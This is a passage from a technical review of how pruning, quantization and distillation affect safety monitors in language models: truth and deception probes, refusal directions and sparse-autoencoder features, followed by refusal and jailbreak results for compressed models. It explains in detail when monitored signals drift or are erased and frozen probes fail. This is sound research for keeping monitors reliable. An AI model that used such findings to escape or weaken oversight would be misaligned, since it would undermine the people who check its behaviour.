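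The loss of ability may explain part of the loss of signal. A truth probe can only read information the model still contains, so if pruning has removed the link between Bhopal and India, the activations can't show whether the statement is true. One could test this by asking the pruned model about the same statements and measuring the probe's accuracy on those the model still answers correctly. Detecting a request for help with a cyberattack depends less on individual facts, so a harmful-request probe might lose less signal. The October 2026 submission on frozen harm probes is consistent with this, since it found mainly a shift in scores after 2:4 pruning.

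The pruning experiment also provides evidence on whether calibration data cause the erasure. If Wanda removes the truth signal because the model rarely uses it on ordinary web text, calibrating on text about true and false beliefs should help. Fu and colleagues replaced half of their 128 calibration samples with expanded answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average accuracy of each probe on the Wanda-pruned Llama 3.1 8B changed by less than one percentage point. This is evidence against the calibration explanation, but it is not decisive, because the sample shown in the paper contains only correct answers, and such text may do little to protect weights that distinguish true statements from false ones.

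### Truth probes after 4-bit quantization

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group of researchers, ran a similar test on quantized models. They trained logistic-regression probes on every layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and of a 4-bit version made with AWQ, and again tested each probe on a topic absent from its training data. In both models, accuracy rose steeply through the lower layers and levelled off near 100% in the upper ones. Rounding to 4 bits therefore erased little or none of the truth signal that a linear probe can detect.

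Fu and colleagues also tested the probes under four instructions, one telling the model to be honest and three telling it to be deceptive. The deceptive instructions often led the models to give false answers, but the probes' accuracy at each layer was nearly the same under all four. A deception monitor has to handle this situation, where the answer is false but the activations still distinguish true statements from false ones.

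The near-perfect scores aren't directly comparable with those from the pruning experiment. The quantization experiment prompted the model to label each statement "True" or "False", and the probes read the token just before its answer. The pruning experiment gave the model only the statement. A model about to label a statement is more likely to represent its truth at that position, which may be why even the original model's probes scored higher in the quantization experiment.

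The quantization result also can't be assumed to hold at much lower precision. The 4-bit model's own answers were almost as accurate as the original's, with 95% correct for affirmative statements compared with 97%. In one 2-bit version of the same model, accuracy fell to 68% for affirmative statements and to 49%, no better than guessing, for negated ones. A truth probe might still work on that model, but this would need a separate test.

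### The refusal direction after pruning and quantization

Chhabra and Khalili searched each compressed model for the direction that still controlled refusal. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction for every layer and each token position after the user's request, then used 32 more prompts of each kind to select the candidate with the strongest control over refusal. The selected direction can therefore come from a different layer or token position in each model.

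The table compares the directions selected before and after compression. The cosine is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. Positions are counted backwards from the last token of the prompt.

| Model and compression | Layer | Token position | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Wanda, general instructions | 14 → 14 | 1st → 5th from end | 0.54 |
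| Llama 2 7B, Wanda, refused requests | 14 → 12 | 1st → 5th from end | 0.35 |
| Llama 2 7B, magnitude pruning | 14 → 12 | 1st → 5th from end | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda, general instructions | 12 → 12 | 5th from end, unchanged | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, Wanda, refused requests | 12 → 13 | unclear | 0.73 |
| Both models, 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | unchanged | unchanged | 0.99 or higher |

The layer or the token position changed in four of the five pruned models and in none of the four quantized ones. For one Llama 3 model, it is unclear whether the token position changed, because the paper gives two different original positions for Llama 3. If the fifth token from the end is the correct original position, only the layer changed in that model.

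In the pruned Llama 2, the strongest refusal signal may now be four tokens before the last token, which is the only one that probes like Duan's read. A probe refitted at the last token could then perform poorly, as if pruning had erased the signal, even though a probe at the earlier token would work. A developer who refits a probe after pruning should therefore search over layers and token positions again. Probes that pool over many tokens are less exposed to this problem because they already include both positions.

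However, the move doesn't prove that the signal at the original position became weak. If two positions were almost equally good before pruning, a small change could reverse their order, especially with only 32 validation prompts of each kind. Chhabra and Khalili also selected directions by their effect on the model's refusals, whereas a monitor only needs a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

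The low cosines are also hard to interpret because the Llama 2 comparisons are between directions at different token positions, and those directions may have differed just as much in the original model. If pruning had simply rotated the direction, a cosine of 0.34 would reduce a frozen probe's AUC from 0.93 to about 0.69 under the cosine rule. Only one pruned model, the Llama 3 model calibrated on general instructions, allows a comparison at the same layer and position. Its cosine of 0.90, a rotation of about 26°, would reduce the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.91.

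Chhabra and Khalili argue that pruned models are less safe than quantized ones because pruning moves the direction. Their results fit this explanation only loosely. Llama 2 calibrated on refused requests had a cosine of 0.35, yet it complied with 17% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16% before pruning. Llama 3 calibrated on general instructions kept a cosine of 0.90, but the success rate of one kind of attack rose from 1% to 13%. A developer can't use a model's refusals to infer how far a monitored direction has moved, or use that movement to infer how often the model will refuse.

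The evidence on quantization is more consistent. A cosine of at least 0.99 means a rotation of 8° or less, which would hardly affect a frozen probe, and Duan found that frozen probes lost almost no performance after quantization.

### Distillation on harmless data

Distillation can move the refusal direction a long way even if the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into small chat models from the same family that already had safety training: Llama 3.1 8B into Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B into Gemma 2 2B, and Qwen2.5 7B into Qwen2.5 3B. The students learned from about 11,400 harmless instructions and answers in Dolly, a public dataset. The training loss weighted the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities equally.

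The researchers trained two versions of each student on the same content, one with text in the model's chat template, which marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin, and the other with plain text. They then estimated the refusal direction from harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and harmless ones in Dolly, always using the chat template.

They reported the cosine between the new and old directions, and the projection gap, which is the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activations along the model's own refusal direction. The last column of the table multiplies the gap by the cosine to estimate how much of the original gap remains along the old direction, which matters for a monitor that keeps using that direction.

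| Student | Training format | Cosine | Projection gap | Share of original gap | Share along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | chat | 0.53 | 368.8 → 175.6 | 48% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 2B | plain | 0.99 | 368.8 → 355.8 | 96% | 96% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | chat | 0.75 | 20.4 → 18.5 | 91% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | plain | 0.97 | 20.4 → 20.9 | 102% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | chat | 0.54 | 118.5 → 83.2 | 70% | 38% |
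| Qwen2.5 3B | plain | 0.99 | 118.5 → 110.7 | 93% | 93% |

After training in chat format, the Llama student's direction turned by about 41° but its gap shrank by only 9%, which looks mostly like drift. The Gemma student's direction turned by about 58° and its gap halved, so some of the signal may have been lost. Training on plain text left both measures almost unchanged in all three families.

The gap alone can't establish erasure, because a probe's AUC depends on the gap divided by the spread of the activations. If distillation halves both, a refitted probe works as well as before. Refitting a probe to each student and measuring its AUC would resolve this, but Budathoki and colleagues measured only the averages.

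The test format may also explain part of the contrast. The researchers measured every direction in the chat template, which the plain-text students' distillation had not used. Distillation may have changed how these students process plain text more than how they process chat, and the plain-text Gemma student's answers suggest that it did. Its compliance with SORRY-Bench requests rose from 16% before distillation to 19% after when the requests were in chat format, but from 20% to 41% when they were in plain text. After plain-text distillation, a monitor that reads chat-formatted traffic might remain reliable, but one that reads unformatted documents might not.

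Another complication is that the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as the training data, so the new direction may partly separate familiar kinds of prompt from unfamiliar ones. Tsatsos found that directions unrelated to safety rotated about as much as the safety direction did. Budathoki and colleagues report no such control, so it's unclear whether chat-format training affected refusal in particular or the whole representation.

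The teacher's probabilities probably aren't the main cause. Students fine-tuned on the reference answers alone, in chat format, complied with SORRY-Bench requests about as often as the distilled students did. For Gemma, the rates were 53% with fine-tuning and 51% with distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations may therefore put a monitor at similar risk.

These results cover only a narrow form of distillation. All the students started with safety training, learned only from harmless data and changed only through small LoRA adapters. The experiment compares each student with itself before distillation, not with its teacher, so the results apply to a monitor that a developer had already built for the small model. A probe built for the teacher would also have to transfer to a different architecture.

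### Pruning, quantization and distillation compared

The experiments used different models, prompts and measures, so the table below compares them only roughly. The ranges for refitted truth probes after pruning exclude contrast-consistent search.

| Change | Rotation of the safety or refusal direction | Evidence about the remaining signal |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantization | 8° or less | refitted truth probes stay near 100% in upper layers at 4 bits |
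| Wanda pruning at 50% | 26° in the one comparison at a fixed position | refitted truth probes lose 6 to 15 points |
| Distillation in plain format | 8° to 14° | gap keeps 93% to 102% of its size |
| Distillation in chat format | 41° to 58° | gap keeps 48% to 91% of its size |
| DeepSeek's distillation, tested by Tsatsos | 31° to 35° | a refitted probe on Llama improves slightly |

Pruning at 50% provides the clearest evidence of partial erasure, because several kinds of refitted probe got worse on three different models. Refitted probes also got worse as sparsity rose, as predicted. For distillation, the training recipe matters more than whether the training is called distillation. A small adapter trained on about 11,400 harmless examples in chat format moved the refusal direction further than DeepSeek's training on 800,000 samples moved the safety direction. But Tsatsos tested plain-text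 prompts, which might have made the effect of chat-format training harder to see.

After chat-format distillation, refitting the probe is a promising repair, at least for models in which the gap remained, such as the Llama student. After heavy pruning, a new truth probe would recover only part of the original accuracy. The choice of probe also matters more than it did before pruning. On Llama 3.1 8B, the truth-and-polarity probe's lead over logistic regression grew from 3 to 8 points.

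### Layer removal

None of these experiments removed whole layers. The closest study, *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025), used probes to decide how many layers to cut from BERT and Gemma 2B before fine-tuning them to classify software vulnerabilities. The probes, which the paper calls linear but which were small neural networks, estimated the complexity of code from the activations at each layer. In Gemma, the probes' accuracy stopped improving at about layer 5, so the researchers removed the 13 layers above it. The shortened model's accuracy at classifying vulnerabilities was generally within 3% of the full model's, whereas removing 13 layers at random lowered accuracy by at least 20%.

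The researchers also added a constant to the probes' accuracy to forecast how well a compressed model would perform after fine-tuning. For the uncompressed BERT, the precision forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points with one complexity measure and 7 with the other. But BERT's precision was similar on all three datasets, between 79.5% and 87.1%. Predicting each dataset's precision as the average of the other two would have given an average error of about 4.5 points without any probe.

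Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues did not refit the probes after compression, so their study can't show whether the complexity signal drifted or weakened. It does illustrate an advantage of cutting layers only from the top. The remaining layers keep the same inputs and weights, so a frozen probe on one of them produces exactly the same scores as before until someone fine-tunes the shortened model. But a monitor halfway up the 18-layer Gemma, the relative depth at which Google's researchers placed their probes in Gemini, would have no layer left to read.

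## Measurements of individual features after pruning and quantization

A probe reduces an activation vector to one score, so its accuracy doesn't show which parts of the vector changed when the model was compressed. Sparse autoencoders split each vector into features that researchers can compare one at a time between the original and compressed models. The results also matter directly for monitors that read such features instead of using a probe.

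### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild the activations of one layer of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations z, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then uses z to rebuild x:

z = σ(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂ while keeping most features inactive. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) uses a k-sparse version to control sparsity directly, in which σ keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature's column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the rebuilt vector x̂. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

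One way to measure whether features survive compression is to keep the original model's feature dictionary, run the same text through the original and compressed models, and correlate each feature's activity between the two. Like a frozen probe, this method can't distinguish a feature that has drifted from one that has been erased.

Researchers can also train a new dictionary on the compressed model and look for features that point in nearly the same direction as the old ones. This resembles refitting a probe, but it can't reliably show that a feature was erased either. With the usual cut-off, a cosine similarity of 0.7, a feature that has turned by more than about 46° counts as lost, although a new probe could still read it. A feature may also be missing from the new dictionary by chance, because training starts from random weights.

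### Matching features in pruned models

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó used the second method on three small models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They removed up to 60% of the weights, by magnitude or with Wanda, and trained k-sparse dictionaries on a middle layer of each version. They counted a feature as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's dictionary were each other's nearest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

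| Model (perplexity before pruning) | Weights removed | Features surviving, magnitude | Features surviving, Wanda | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 20% | 73% | 84% | 94 | 286 |
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 30% | 52% | 67% | 333 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B (64) | 60% | 1% | 17% | over 1 million | 110,751 |
| Gemma 2 2B (410) | 30% | 21% | 79% | 2,359 | 489 |
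| Llama 3.2 1B (18) | 50% | 51% | 71% | 2,583 | 53 |

Wanda preserved more features in every comparison, and 3.7 times as many in Gemma 2 at 30% sparsity.

Many of these models barely worked. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p(next token), so guessing uniformly among N tokens gives a perplexity of N. Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a perplexity above a million is worse than random guessing. For comparison, *TRIM* (2025) reports that Wanda at 60% sparsity raised the perplexity of Llama 2 7B only from 5.5 to 10.8. The results for heavily pruned Gemma models therefore describe models that nobody would release. The Llama 3.2 results with Wanda are more realistic, since perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9 at 30% sparsity.

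Borobia and colleagues suggest that their short context of 256 tokens inflated the perplexity of 410 they measured for the unpruned Gemma 2. A later study supports this, finding that the same model had a perplexity of 459 in separate 256-token blocks and 46 when each prediction could draw on a longer context. But the short context can't explain why Wanda gave Gemma 3 a higher perplexity than magnitude pruning at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. This result contradicts the paper's statement that Wanda did better throughout, and it may be due to a fault in the pruning or the evaluation.

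Google's published dictionary for the original Gemma 3 still fitted the activations after Wanda had removed half the weights. That pruned model had a perplexity of 34,020, which also weakens the paper's encouraging result. A few very large coordinates may account for most of the variance in the activations. In the original model, Google's dictionary reconstructed nearly all of the variance with only about 11 active features, whereas Borobia and colleagues' own dictionaries, trained on activations rescaled to unit variance, left 37% unexplained with 64 active features.

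### Do surviving features matter more?

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the features that survived were more important to the model. They compared the 100 best-matched features with the 100 worst-matched, setting one feature at a time to zero and measuring the change in the model's next-token probabilities. The average KL divergence was almost the same for both groups. In the unpruned Gemma 3, for example, the averages were 0.695 and 0.696. They conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

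The experiment was probably too insensitive to support that conclusion. The researchers removed a feature by replacing the activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, with that feature set to zero, and compared the result with the original model's output. The measured effect therefore includes the reconstruction error, which was 36% to 41% of the variance in the unpruned models. A typical feature is active on fewer than 1% of tokens, so removing it would have changed little or nothing in most of the 64 test prompts. Subtracting the effect of a reconstruction with every feature left in place would give a fairer test.

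### Shared seeds and the match rate

When Borobia and colleagues trained dictionaries on the same model from different random seeds, which set the starting weights, only 1.1% to 3.9% of features matched. Between the original and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% matched. The researchers argue that this large gap shows that the effects of pruning are real.

However, they used seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between models, so the two dictionaries apparently started from the same weights. A pruned model's dictionary is unlikely to match the original's better than two dictionaries of the original match each other, so with different seeds the match between original and pruned models would probably also be below 4%. Most of the 50% to 80% match must therefore depend on the shared seed.

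This problem has a precedent. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that Google initialized every dictionary in its Gemma Scope collection with the same seed. They think this probably explains why other researchers had found good matches between dictionaries from neighbouring layers.

A shared seed may make mismatches easier to interpret. If the same activations allow many equally good dictionaries, starting from the same weights may lead training to the same one, so a failure to match would reflect a real change in the activations. But if training barely moves a feature from its starting direction, the feature will match itself regardless of pruning.

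The very low match between seeds makes the second possibility a serious concern. Using the same cosine cut-off, Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features matched across seeds in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. Those dictionaries were trained on a billion tokens, and the Pythia ones on eight billion. Borobia and colleagues extracted activations from only 1.5 million tokens and reused them many times. Both other studies found that longer training made dictionaries agree more.

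The researchers could settle the matter by matching the original model's seed 0 dictionary with a pruned model's seed 1 dictionary, or by measuring how far each feature moved during training, but the paper reports neither check.

### Why Wanda preserves more features

The advantage of Wanda over magnitude pruning doesn't depend on the seeds, because experiments with fixed dictionaries show it too. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, applied published dictionaries to four models at 50% sparsity. They also derived an upper limit on how much worse a fixed dictionary's reconstruction can get. For a given dictionary, the limit depends on the average squared change in the layer's output:

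ε² = average of ‖ΔW·x‖² = Σ λ_i · ‖ΔW·v_i‖²

Here x is the layer's input, ΔW is the change to its weights, the v_i are the principal directions of the input, and λ_i is the average squared input along each. Magnitude pruning does not use λ, while Wanda accounts for the size of each input separately. SparseGPT also accounts for how the inputs vary together, so the theory predicts that it does the least damage. But Wanda did slightly better than SparseGPT on most measures for Gemma 2 2B, so the evidence supports only the prediction that magnitude pruning does more damage than the other two.

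The damage was greatest in the middle layers, where developers often place probes. Tests of particular features revealed it much more clearly than measures of overall reconstruction. In one test, Gupte and colleagues deleted the ten features most closely tied to one class of text and checked whether this impaired a classifier for that class without affecting the classifiers for other classes. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, the score on this test fell by 79% after magnitude pruning and by 28% after Wanda. A score for how well the reconstructed activations preserved the model's predictions fell only from 0.989 to 0.964 after magnitude pruning and didn't fall at all after Wanda.

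Retraining the dictionary seems to improve overall reconstruction only slightly. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared the original dictionary with a new one on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B after Wanda pruning had removed half the weights. The original explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. However, overall reconstruction can be good even when individual features are damaged, as the deletion test shows.

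### Correlating features after rounding

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) used the same dictionary throughout, so the choice of seed can't explain the changes. Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the same Wikipedia text through each version, and calculated the correlation between each feature's activity before and after rounding. Features with a correlation above 0.9 counted as survivors, those between 0.5 and 0.9 as degraded, and those below 0.5 as damaged. Duan included only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model.

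| Bits per weight | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +18% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

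A correlation of 0.9 is a demanding standard. If rounding adds independent noise whose variance is r times the feature's own variance, the correlation is

c = 1 / √(1 + r)

The feature drops below 0.9 when r exceeds about 0.23, and below 0.5 only when r exceeds 3. After quantization to 6 bits, nearly half of the Gemma features had dropped below 0.9, but none had dropped below 0.5.

### Perplexity as a guide to internal change

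At 7 bits, Gemma predicted text better than the original model, yet 18.7% of its active features had degraded. The improvement appeared in all five text samples Duan tried. With a longer context, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%, although only half the features survived. A developer who chose a bit width by perplexity would have had no warning that features had degraded.

Perplexity can miss such changes because it averages over every token, so a feature that matters for few tokens hardly affects it. Errors in different features can also cancel out before they reach the output. Duan suggests that mild rounding may have acted as a kind of regularization in Gemma, but does not test this. The original Gemma's perplexity was unusually high even with the longer context, so the improvement may not occur under more standard conditions.

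The evidence from Pythia doesn't depend on such an improvement. At 6 bits, 62% of the features at layer 4 survived, compared with 99.95% at layer 2. Both figures come from the same rounded model, so a single perplexity value can accompany almost no damage at layer 2 and a great deal at layer 4. The two layers have different dictionaries, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a developer would need to measure the layer that the monitor reads.

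Duan also compared the features lost under 6-bit rounding with those lost when magnitude pruning removed about 17% of the weights, which had a similar effect on perplexity. The number of features lost under both methods, divided by the number lost under either, was 0.86 for Pythia and 0.79 for Gemma. If the two methods had damaged features independently, these ratios would have been about 0.24 and 0.37.

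Pruning degraded more Gemma features than rounding did, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.793. The measured overlap was 0.792, which means pruning also degraded almost every feature that rounding degraded. This may be partly because both methods remove small weights, since 6-bit rounding sets the smallest ones to zero. The comparison doesn't cover Wanda or higher sparsity.

### Are rare features more fragile?

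Both studies found that compression was more likely to damage frequently used features than rarely used ones, contrary to the redundancy argument. In Gemma 3 after 30% magnitude pruning, Borobia and colleagues matched 76% of the rarest fifth of features but only 15% of the most frequent fifth. In the more realistic case of Llama 3.2 with 30% Wanda pruning, the figures were 96% and 57%. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest fifth to the most frequent. Duan found that frequent features were more likely to degrade under both rounding and pruning.

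The shared seed could have produced the pattern in the matching experiment. A k-sparse autoencoder mainly updates the features active on the current token, so a rare feature receives fewer updates and may stay closer to its starting direction. It would then match its counterpart more often even if pruning affected all features equally. When seeds differ, rare features usually match less well. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, features that almost never reappeared fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those that almost always did.

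Duan's fixed dictionary avoids this problem, which makes the agreement between the studies more convincing. But Duan found that a feature's strength mattered more than its frequency. The best single predictor of survival at 6 bits was peak activation, the highest value a feature reached on the test text. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. In Pythia, 13% and 96% survived. These results are consistent with the explanation that rounding adds noise and strong features stand out above it.

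Sarkar and Deka based their prediction for narrow students on average squared activation, which combines frequency and strength. Duan's results support the part about strength but count against the part about frequency. Neither Duan nor Borobia and colleagues trained a smaller student, so their results don't test the prediction itself.

Duan's results also omit the rarest features, because the 0.1% cut-off excluded 9,240 of Gemma's 16,384 features and 27,080 of Pythia's 32,768. A feature specific to nerve-agent synthesis would almost certainly be among those excluded. A low firing rate also does not mean that a feature represents specialized knowledge. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the features in their dictionaries, and 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, which tended to be rare, mentioned fragments of words, compared with 11% for stable features.

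Borobia and colleagues advise developers to check how often safety-relevant features fire, because features that fire rarely are more likely to survive compression. The evidence for this is too weak to predict whether a particular feature will survive. It would be safer to measure that feature before and after compression, on text that activates it.

### Why probes seem to survive 4-bit rounding when features don't

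Only 12% of the active features in Gemma 2 2B survived 4-bit quantization. Yet Duan's frozen probes lost almost no AUC at 4 bits, and some of them were on the chat version of the same model. Bakker and Louizos also found that quantization affected probes much less than fine-tuning did. At least three differences could explain why the probes held up better than the features.

**Cruder rounding.** In the feature study, Duan used one step size for each output of a weight matrix, so a single outlier could coarsen the rounding of 2,000 or more weights. The probe study that covered Gemma used NF4, a 4-bit format that normally sets a separate scale for each block of 64 weights. At 4 bits, Duan's method changed weights by 21% of their average size and raised Gemma's perplexity by 46%. Duan did not measure features in an NF4 model, so this explanation is untested.

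Lowering the strict survival threshold from a correlation of 0.9 to 0.8 raised the share of Pythia's features counted as surviving at 6 bits from 62% to 80%. A probe's AUC may change little when features are moderately degraded, because it depends only on how the probe ranks examples. But the threshold can't explain the low survival for Gemma at 4 bits, where more than half the features had correlations below 0.5.

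A probe combines many features, so noise in one may cancel noise in another. Suppose 100 features vary together with a standard deviation of 1, and rounding adds independent noise with the same standard deviation to each. Each feature has a correlation of 0.71 with its original activity, but the average of the 100 features has a correlation of 0.995 with the original average, so the output of a probe that uses the average hardly changes.

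Averaging helps only if the noise is more independent across features than their normal variation is. If the features also vary independently of one another, averaging shrinks the signal and the noise equally, and the correlation of the average stays at 0.71. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 would then fall to about 0.88. Nobody appears to have measured which case better describes a quantized model.

The two studies also used different inputs. One measured features on every token of Wikipedia text, while the other applied probes to the last token of prompts written to show a property clearly. Strongly active features survive best, so such prompts may make a probe look more robust than it would be on borderline requests. A direct test would apply one rounding method to one model, then measure, on the same prompts, a frozen probe and the features that contribute most to its score.

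## Safety tests on the outputs of compressed models

Most research on the safety of compressed models doesn't involve a monitor. Researchers give the same prompts to a model before and after compression and score its text for refusals, harmful answers, stereotypes or errors. This work covers more models and methods than the probe studies. It shows how much harmful output a monitor would have to catch, but not whether the monitor still works after compression.

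### Equal averages and unequal losses

The idea that a model can be seriously damaged while its average accuracy stays good comes from work on image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of image. For each class, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average.

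| Compression | Average accuracy | Classes with a significant relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.6% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.7% | 58 |
| 8-bit fixed-point | 76.5% | 119 |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance level, about 50 classes would show a significant change by chance, so the results for 30% pruning and 16-bit weights are close to what we would expect if compression had no effect. At 70% sparsity the effect is clear. Average accuracy fell by less than two points, but more than a third of the classes changed significantly, and the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

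Hooker and colleagues also looked for individual images on which most pruned networks chose a different label from most unpruned ones. At 90% sparsity they found 5,136, about a tenth of the test set. The unpruned networks classified only 40% of these images correctly, so the images were already hard before pruning. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as rock crab or fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The evidence is weaker at 50% sparsity, where 2,193 images changed label, only slightly more than the 2,019 that changed with nearly lossless 16-bit weights.

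Later work, including *QuantiBias* (discussed below), found similar unevenness in language models. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) counted how often quantization flipped an answer between biased and unbiased. Most flips occurred where the model was uncertain, and they affected some social groups more than others. In a quantized Llama 3.2 1B, 13 of 32 answers about pansexual people flipped, mostly in the same direction. This example comes from the paper's list of groups with the most lopsided changes, so it overstates the typical effect. Compression also affects capabilities unevenly. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same compression settings to twelve public models, and the changes in mathematics, coding and question answering differed by a factor of about 100 across the models.

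### Refusals in UniComp

*UniComp* compares pruning, quantization and distillation on the same two chat models. Its safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of requests for misuse, and avoidance of needless refusals on XSTest. von Rad and colleagues divide the compressed model's result on each test by the original's and average the three ratios as percentages, so 100 means no change. The table also gives the share of misuse requests that each model refused.

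| Compression | Llama 3.1 8B: safety score | Llama: misuse refused | Qwen2.5 7B: safety score | Qwen: misuse refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87.0% | 100 | 91.0% |
| Wanda, 50% | 100.7 | 77.9% | 76.7 | 85.9% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 95.7 | 59.5% | 89.3 | 83.8% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 100.9 | 80.1% | 78.3 | 81.9% |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99.1 | 68.3% | 92.3 | 79.4% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 98.0 | 87.1% | 93.1 | 89.4% |
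| GPTQ, 4-bit | 84.4 | 88.7% | 86.8 | 87.9% |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 101.9 | 87.3% | 96.3 | 89.6% |
| Depth pruning, then distillation | 86.4 | 36.0% | – | – |
| Width pruning, then distillation | 84.2 | 35.6% | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone (distillation) | – | – | 71.9 | 81.2% |

The safety score is an average, so it can hide losses on individual tests. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama refused 59.5% of misuse requests, down from 87.0%, but its safety score was still 95.7 because its results on the other two tests improved. A model that refuses fewer requests of every kind tends to do better on a test for needless refusals, which offsets some of the loss in the score.

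The jailbreak results are also doubtful. The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on only 8 of 13 jailbreak answers in a validation sample. Moreover, 13 of the paper's 19 jailbreak scores match a misuse score to two decimal places, and the matching score is nearly always for a different model. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table may contain errors.

These doubts affect the best-known conclusion of von Rad and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of −0.04 between the safety score and retained performance across 17 compressed models. If misuse refusal replaces the safety score, the correlation is about 0.83. Models that kept their general abilities therefore mostly kept refusing misuse requests, and the reported lack of correlation comes from the jailbreak and XSTest results.

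Developers still need to run the safety test, because the performance measure in that calculation includes reasoning, multilingual tasks and instruction following, whereas developers often rely on knowledge tests. The depth-pruned Llama scored 60.9 on MMLU, almost the same as the original's 61.4, but refused only 36% of misuse requests. Nvidia removed layers from this model and retrained it, so either step could have caused the loss of refusals.

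### Human ratings of quantized models

Automatic judges make mistakes, so human ratings are a useful check. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) filtered an older benchmark to get 1,067 difficult safety questions, and five linguists rated the answers of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrara (2026) says in *QuantiBias* that the full study covered 66 quantized variants, so only a few of them have human ratings.

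The linguists judged 7.4% of the original model's answers unsafe, compared with 7.8% for a 4-bit version made with QUIK and 13.5% for a 2-bit version made with QuIP#. Another 6.3% of the 2-bit model's answers were gibberish or repetition, up from 0.7%. They counted these separately because a broken answer is neither a refusal nor a harmful reply. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that accept images. Those models' refusals deteriorated sharply between 30% and 50% sparsity when pruned with Wanda, while 4-bit quantization preserved them better.

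For the remaining models, Kharinaev and colleagues used a language model as the judge. It agreed with the human raters 92% of the time. The table gives the share of answers it rated safe.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0% | 77.9% |
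| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3% | 70.1% |

No method was safest for both models. QUIK did not measurably reduce Llama's safety but was the worst 4-bit method for Mistral. The number of bits did not reliably predict safety either, since Llama gave safer answers at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QuIP#. The QUIK result for Llama shows that quantization does not always degrade safety, although *Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every technique it tested did.

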